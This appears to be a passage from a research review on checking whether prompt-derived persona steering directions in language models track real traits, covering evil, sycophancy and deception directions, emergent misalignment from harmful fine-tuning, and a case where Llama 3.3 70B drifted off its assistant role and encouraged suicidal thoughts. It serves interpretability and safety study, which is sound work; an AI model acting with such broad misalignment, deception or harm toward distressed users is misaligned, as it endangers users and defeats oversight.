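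Random directions of the same length are the most basic control. Researchers need to compare their effect on the trait score with that of the trait direction, because a random vector can change the logits just as much. Fully random vectors spread over dimensions in which activations hardly vary, so Gao and colleagues also tested random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, which are a harder control.

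Directions for other traits are a stricter control than random vectors. Suppose the evil and rudeness directions have a cosine of 0.44, the typical value estimated earlier for different traits. Suppose also that the evil score rises fastest along the evil direction. Under weak steering, a rudeness vector of the same length would produce 44% of the evil vector's effect. Random vectors would have almost no effect, so a researcher who used only random controls could mistake general unpleasantness for evil.

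*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) extracts directions for pairs of behaviours from the same fine-tuned model and steers with each while measuring both behaviours. It then removes from one direction its component along the other and steers again. If the modified direction no longer affects the behaviour it was extracted for, the original direction probably worked through what the two directions have in common. If the effect remains, the direction contains something more specific to that behaviour.

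Researchers should also steer in the negative direction and try removing the trait where it occurs naturally. Im and Li found that subtracting the difference of means suppressed behaviours better than subtracting directions found by other methods. Removal instead tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction's natural value. Subtracting the whole projection is crude, since a projection of zero may itself be unusual. Setting the projection to a value from a matched harmless case, as Che and Li do, avoids this problem. Removing random directions and other traits' directions in the same way would show whether any loss of the trait is specific to that trait's direction.

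If removing a direction stops the behaviour and the controls don't, that is good evidence that the model uses the direction. A failed removal is harder to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model can hold the same information in several features and at several tokens, so it can recover what the researcher removed from one place. If either of two components is enough to make a reply malicious, adding one makes the reply malicious, but removing only one has no effect. This is why the paper prefers steering in both directions to removal. Che and Li's rescue test can help, because restoring one of two redundant components may bring the behaviour back even though removing one didn't stop it.

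A failed steering test doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the trait. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 pairs of concepts. For some pairs, a nonlinear classifier could read the concepts from the activations, but steering with a difference of means had no effect. The direction separating the two average activations didn't line up with the directions that change the model's output.

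## Checking a direction against evidence that does not come from prompts

A steering test applies a direction extracted from prompts to a model, and a judge model then checks the output for the trait those prompts described. To learn whether the direction tracks a trait the model has, researchers need evidence that does not come from the prompts.

A model's own trait can mean a disposition it shows without being asked, such as flattering users in ordinary conversations, or a trait that training put there, so that the experimenter knows it is present. In both cases, the direction passes the test if its readings on text written without a trait prompt predict a separate measure of the model's behaviour.

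Many traits meet the first definition. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering adds no more than 10 points. By that rule, 24 of their 53 traits were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful. But a constant trait is hard to use as a test. If a model is always equally patient, its readings on a patience direction cannot correlate with how patient it is. The trait has to vary between conversations, between models, or between versions of a model before and after training.

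### One description, used several times

In the persona-vector pipeline, the prompts and the judge's rubric come from the same trait description. The judge uses the rubric to filter the responses that go into the direction, then again to score the steered replies. A high score therefore shows that the pipeline is consistent with itself. Replacing the judge doesn't make the check less circular, because the new judge uses the same rubric.

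In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a tool that predicts a chatbot's personality from its system prompt. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to write opposed instructions for eight traits, then computed directions from the replies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The tool projects the activation at the last token of a user's system prompt onto each direction.

To validate the scores, they had Haiku write 25 more system prompts per trait, five at each level from 1 to 5. The requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variance in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity. It explained about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. They also used these prompts to choose the layer, which makes the figures somewhat too high. The larger problem is that Haiku wrote both the extraction prompts and the test prompts, and the test doesn't measure the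 chatbot's behavior. It shows that the scores can recover the trait level Haiku was asked to write into a system prompt. A prompt asking for a level-5 sycophant may well produce one, but the validation would give the same result if it didn't.

This circularity also affected a study in which 80 people designed chatbots and predicted their traits. The participants' predictions differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits, and Karny and colleagues concluded that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the scores could equally be wrong. Shorter system prompts gave larger scores even when the content was equivalent, so the scores depended on something other than the trait. The researchers had recorded every conversation, so independent raters could have scored the chatbots' actual replies to determine whether the predictions or the original scores were more accurate.

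### Stable scores can be wrong

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use trait directions to give a model a personality score. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), needs positive, negative and neutral prompts for each of the Big Five traits. A judge scores the positive and negative replies, giving averages $s_+$ and $s_-$. The method then finds how far the neutral replies lie along the line between the two sets of activations:

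$$c = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{neutral}} - \bar h_-)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{score} = s_- + c\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

Here $v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$, and the method limits $c$ to between 0 and 1. This is the same scale as Braun's $\kappa$, except that the two averages are at 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1.

Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten sets of prompts and compared the spread of their results with that of other methods. The table gives averages and standard deviations across different questions for some of their results.

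| Model and trait | 120-item questionnaire | Judge's score for free answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, extraversion | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, agreeableness | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.69 | 93.4 ± 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, conscientiousness | 77.7 ± 5.2 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, neuroticism | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

PVNI had the smallest spread for every trait, though sometimes by a small margin. When the researchers reworded the opposed instructions instead of changing the questions, the standard deviation of its scores was at most 1.6 points in these two models. This test is close to the missing paraphrase experiment, but it measures the scores rather than the cosines between the directions.

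But the methods disagree by much more than their spreads. For Llama's neuroticism, PVNI gives 32 and the judge gives 12, and we can't tell from a standard deviation of 1.1 which is closer to the truth.

A confound that recurs in every set of prompts would produce this kind of stable error. Suppose the extraversion prompts make replies both more outgoing and more enthusiastic in tone, and the two changes contribute equally to the squared length of $v$. If the model's ordinary replies are 20% of the way up on outgoingness but 80% of the way up on enthusiasm, then $c$ is 0.5. If the judge's averages are 5 and 95, PVNI gives a score of 50, whereas outgoingness alone would give 23. Ten new sets of prompts with the same side effect would all give about 50.

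Ma and colleagues' theory doesn't rule out this possibility, because it assumes that trait scores rise linearly along the direction for small changes. They acknowledge that stable estimates can still be incomplete proxies for a trait if the prompts cover too little. Psychologists similarly distinguish reliability (getting the same answer again) from validity (measuring the intended thing).

### Directions from early in pretraining

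Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to test whether trait directions are present in a model that has only learned to continue text. Their presence would mean that instruction tuning doesn't create them and that they aren't limited to models trained to obey system prompts. Even the earliest usable directions steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the final directions was only about 0.3.

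Neighbouring checkpoints gave similar directions, so the directions changed gradually, with the largest changes early on. The traits also developed at different times. The effect of steering for evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while steering for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. This suggests that the method does not produce a working direction from every set of opposed descriptions, because if it did, steering for humour should have worked too.

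This is good evidence that assistant training didn't create the evil direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents evil. The researchers used the same descriptions of Alex at every checkpoint, so the direction could also reflect other features of those descriptions at every checkpoint. A model could learn to tell menacing language from kindly language long before it learned much about malice. The directions for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during pretraining, which would fit both containing a component of general hostility.

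The cosine of 0.3 is also hard to interpret because each checkpoint wrote its own replies, and the evil replies contained more cruelty for pleasure as training went on. Having every checkpoint read the same set of replies would separate changes in the representation from changes in the writing.

The earliest available checkpoint of Apertus-8B, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, also gave usable directions. But evil directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version of Apertus-8B, whereas the other model's early evil direction still worked after assistant training.

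### Default behaviour against role-play

*The Assistant Axis* takes one side of its contrast from the model's ordinary behaviour, so nobody had to describe what the default assistant is like. The researchers collected 1,200 replies from each model with no system prompt or with a prompt such as "Respond as yourself". They also had each model answer the same questions as 275 characters, including consultants and ghosts. The axis is the average activation for the default replies minus the average for the characters.

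A second calculation supports the result. The researchers found the main component of variation among the characters, which runs from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay 3% of the range from one end of this component, but much nearer the middle on each of the next nine. The cosine similarity between the main component and the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

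The list of characters, which Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write, still matters, because a list without ghosts and leviathans might have produced a different main component. The evidence from a base model has a similar weakness. The researchers gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the chat version's replies and found nearly identical components. Using the same text prevents the replies from differing between models, but both models were then responding to the same differences in vocabulary and tone. The base model could reproduce the components because it recognises the styles.

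A stronger test uses conversations in which the model changes character without being told to. In one, Llama 3.3 70B talked to a simulated user in emotional distress. As the conversation went on, the model's projection onto the axis moved away from the assistant end, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the projection within its normal range mitigated this behaviour.

That result concerns whether the model is acting as the assistant or as someone else, rather than a trait such as malice or flattery, but it also matters for trait directions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the main component again separated typical assistant traits, such as calm and conscientious, from traits such as flippant and bitter. A direction for bitterness may therefore give a high reading whenever the model stops acting as the assistant, whatever character it has taken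 on. Comparing the bitterness direction's predictions with those of the Assistant Axis on the same conversations would show how much it adds to the Axis.

### A direction fitted to choices

Researchers can avoid trait descriptions by fitting a direction to what the model chooses. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which task in each pair the model completed. They used these choices to compute a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that task. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each task's utility from the activation at the end of the task prompt, and used the regression weights as the preference direction.

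This procedure used no persona prompts or rubrics. In Gemma, the predictions correlated with utilities at 0.87 for new tasks and 0.83 for tasks on topics left out of the fitting. The researchers could move the chance that Gemma chose one task over another from about 1% to 99% by adding the direction to the first task's tokens and subtracting it from the second's. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The same method produced no comparable steering effect in Qwen.

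The researchers also tested whether the direction tracked only the type of task. They gave Gemma prewritten replies to harmful and harmless requests. In Gemma's default role, the harmful replies scored 4.52 lower on the direction than the harmless ones. Under a prompt describing a sadist called Damien Kross, they scored 1.15 higher. The gap didn't reverse when a regression was fitted to the same utilities using a separate text-encoding model. In Qwen, the gap on the direction narrowed but didn't reverse.

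The default direction also predicted the preferences of other prompted characters, though sometimes weakly. For the evil character, the direction's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the character's preferences, while the default assistant's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with them. The direction was therefore the better predictor, but it explained only about 6% of the variance. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the full paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits these results better.

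This experiment also shows that directions with a low cosine can give similar readings. Directions fitted separately to seven characters had an average cosine of only 0.09 between them, yet a direction from one character predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that predict preferences, and they don't claim that theirs is the only one.

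Researchers could adapt the method to character traits, although a preference for some tasks over others is not a character trait in the usual sense. For malice, they could record how often a model chooses the more harmful of two tasks in different situations and fit a direction to those choices. They could then compare that direction's readings with those of a direction extracted from evil and kind prompts.

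### Datasets that other researchers built

Another way to make the check less circular is to test the prompt-derived direction on data collected for other purposes. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) did this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, using five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, mainly in Llama 3.2-3B.

For deception, the model played eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. For sycophancy, it played five sycophantic characters and five non-sycophantic ones. The researchers computed one direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations, and another as the main component of variation among the characters, without using the labels. Both directions separated examples of the trait from other examples better than chance on datasets that were not used for training.

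They then trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Classifiers that used only each activation's position along the first three character components usually transferred better than classifiers that used the whole activation. The gains were largest where the whole-activation classifiers did worst, though accuracy sometimes fell when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The character components may leave out some peculiarities of each dataset, which would explain this pattern. Using only three numbers per activation also leaves less room for overfitting, so they included random subspaces as a control in a combined test on deception and sycophancy.

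The test is independent of the extraction prompts, but it still depends partly on prompting. At least two of the deception datasets involve role-playing or instructed deception, so a direction may succeed on them by detecting that a model was told to deceive. The samples are also small, with 22 examples in the smallest test set. Performance is the chance that a random example with the trait scores above a random example without it, where 0.5 is guessing. With 22 examples, this measure has a standard error of about 0.13 for a classifier that is guessing.

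The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. "Sycophancy" may cover two behaviours that the model represents separately, much as agreeing with a false claim differs from praising a bad essay. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are distinct states in the model or a result of how they built the axis. Three of the five datasets come from one benchmark, so its format may partly explain the clusters. Writing examples of both kinds of sycophancy in both formats would separate the effect of format from the effect of behaviour.

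### Directions that training produces

If prompts reveal a direction the model already uses, we might expect fine-tuning a model to have the same property to produce a similar direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for caution about this, although it studied places and mathematical functions, not traits.

In one study, researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on facts about a concept hidden behind a code name. For example, the model learned distances from "City 12345" to other cities and could then work out which city the code name stood for. Training a small adapter in one layer had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector, and training such a vector directly also let the model infer the hidden concept.

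An obvious guess for this vector is the average activation for the real name, such as "London", minus the activation for the code name. Adding the guessed vector worked well in early layers. But for the functions, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the guessed ones, and were no more similar to the guess for their own function than to the guesses for other functions.

A low cosine between a trained vector and one derived from prompts that name the concept is weak evidence that either is wrong. Vectors trained on the same function with different random seeds also had low cosines with one another. Many vectors can solve the training task, and each run finds one of them. The cosine between a trained vector and a prompt-derived one is more informative when compared with the cosine between two training runs. Averaging the vectors from many runs would reduce the part specific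 to each run.

One of Wang and colleagues' tasks is closer to a trait. They trained the model to always choose the safer, or always the riskier, of two options, without telling it which was which. The vector for safe choices pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering", which match the disposition. They compared trained and guessed vectors only for tasks with code names, so it would be informative to compare the safe-choice vector with a direction from prompts that tell the model to be cautious or reckless.

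### Traits planted by fine-tuning

The most direct test is to train a trait into a model and see whether a direction extracted beforehand detects it. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved models along a persona vector and how strongly they then showed the trait. They also found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more evil. Those problems don't describe an evil character, so this case avoids one source of circularity, but scoring the models with the pipeline's own rubric would leave another.

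A strong correlation is also possible when the direction is a poor match for what training changed. Suppose fine-tuning moves model $j$ by $m_j d + e_j$, where $d$ is the true direction of change with length 1, $m_j$ is the amount of the trait and $e_j$ is everything else. The movement along a prompt-derived direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$m_j\cos(d,v) + e_j\cdot v$$

Suppose the cosine between $v$ and the true direction is 0.17, the trait amounts have a standard deviation of 1, and the other changes along $v$ are unrelated to the trait and have a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation is then 0.96, so $v$ would be a useful detector even though only 3% of the true direction's squared length lies along it.

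The value of 0.17 comes from an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice with the original, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once. The feature most associated with the misalignment had a cosine of 0.171 with a prompt-derived direction for a toxic persona, the highest of any feature. This cosine is about ten times the spread expected for random directions, and *Delta-Crosscoder* presents it as support for the persona interpretation. But the same feature had a cosine of 0.175 with a direction for refusal, so the match wasn't specific to toxicity.

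*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) starts with the trained models instead of a trait description. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after harmful training, and named one "toxic persona" for what it represented. This feature was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and steering with it increased or reduced misalignment. Its activity sometimes showed the effect of training before the sampled answers did. These results support the idea that training strengthens a general bad character, but they don't establish that a prompt for "evil" finds the same direction.

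*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines a small set of persona directions that were present in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Keeping these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Adding them to the original model produced broad misalignment, and adding them more strongly had a larger effect. The experiment covers one model, and the paper does not establish whether the directions came from pretraining or from later alignment training.

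Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that different harmful datasets gave very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested this in a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code increased it. So directions taken from trained models can depend on the training data, just as prompt-derived ones depend on the prompts.

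Using trained models doesn't remove confounds either. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses. The paper warns that the difference between the two sets of responses may include content or style, and it doesn't treat the direction as a direct measure of misalignment.

The other result comes from Gilg and colleagues, who trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist. The trained model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The original model's preference direction failed to predict the trained model's preferences, with a correlation of −0.10, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for typical prompted characters in Gemma. The trained model was also given a sadist prompt during measurement, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's direction beat the simple baseline for all 11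 characters that other researchers had trained into it. The two experiments differ in model, character and training data, so we can't tell which difference matters.

### Revealing a direction or recording a performance

The strongest argument that prompts reveal existing directions is that a model needs to represent what kind of person is writing in order to predict the varied text it sees in pretraining. A prompt that describes a cruel person activates this representation, and harmful fine-tuning can strengthen it more easily than it can build a new one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning on a narrow task moves the model along an "evil" direction already present in its weights. The early checkpoints and the interventions on the persona subspace fit this account well. So does Zeng and colleagues' transfer experiment, in which an evil direction from a fine-tuned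 version of gpt-oss-20b raised the original model's evil score to 62 out of 100.

The strongest opposing argument is that a direction extracted from prompts captures how a model acts out a description. The model reads about a villain and writes like one, and the difference of means captures what such writing has in common. Early checkpoints would give a similar direction because they received the same descriptions, and steering would work because it makes the model write that way again. If so, the direction should be least reliable for harm that doesn't resemble the description, such as bad advice in a friendly tone. The weak and unspecific match in *Delta-Crosscoder* fits this view. The failure with the trained sadist does too, although that test used a preference direction rather than one from sadist prompts.

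The two accounts can both be true, since a model may already have a direction for *portraying* villains, so evidence that a direction existed early can't settle whether it tracks a disposition. The distinction between portraying a trait and being disposed to it is smaller if the assistant is itself a character that the model learned to portray, because a malicious assistant and a fictional villain might then depend on much the same directions. This view of the assistant underlies the persona selection model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues discuss. The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute.

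| Evidence | Does it avoid the trait prompts? | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoints | No, the prompts stay the same | Whether the direction predates assistant training |
| Assistant Axis | On the default side only | Whether a direction follows unprompted changes of character |
| Choices between tasks | Yes | Whether a direction found without a description predicts behaviour |
| Outside datasets | In the test data, but not in the direction | Whether readings carry over to other examples of the trait |
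| Fine-tuned traits | In the training data, if nobody generates it from the same description | Whether the direction detects a disposition put there by training |

To distinguish between the accounts with a fine-tuning experiment, researchers would first extract the malice direction and keep it fixed. They would then train malice into several copies of the model at different strengths, using examples of quiet harm that don't resemble the extraction prompts. They would also train control copies to be rude or to have a harmless narrow skill, because any fine-tuning may shift the activations. They could measure malice without the pipeline's rubric by counting how often each copy chooses a harmful task over a harmless one.

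Researchers should take readings on both each copy's own replies and a fixed set of neutral texts. If the readings rise only on the copies' own replies, the direction may be responding to their wording. If the readings also rise on the neutral texts, in proportion to the harmful choices and more than in the rude copies, the direction is detecting a change in the model that the wording can't explain.
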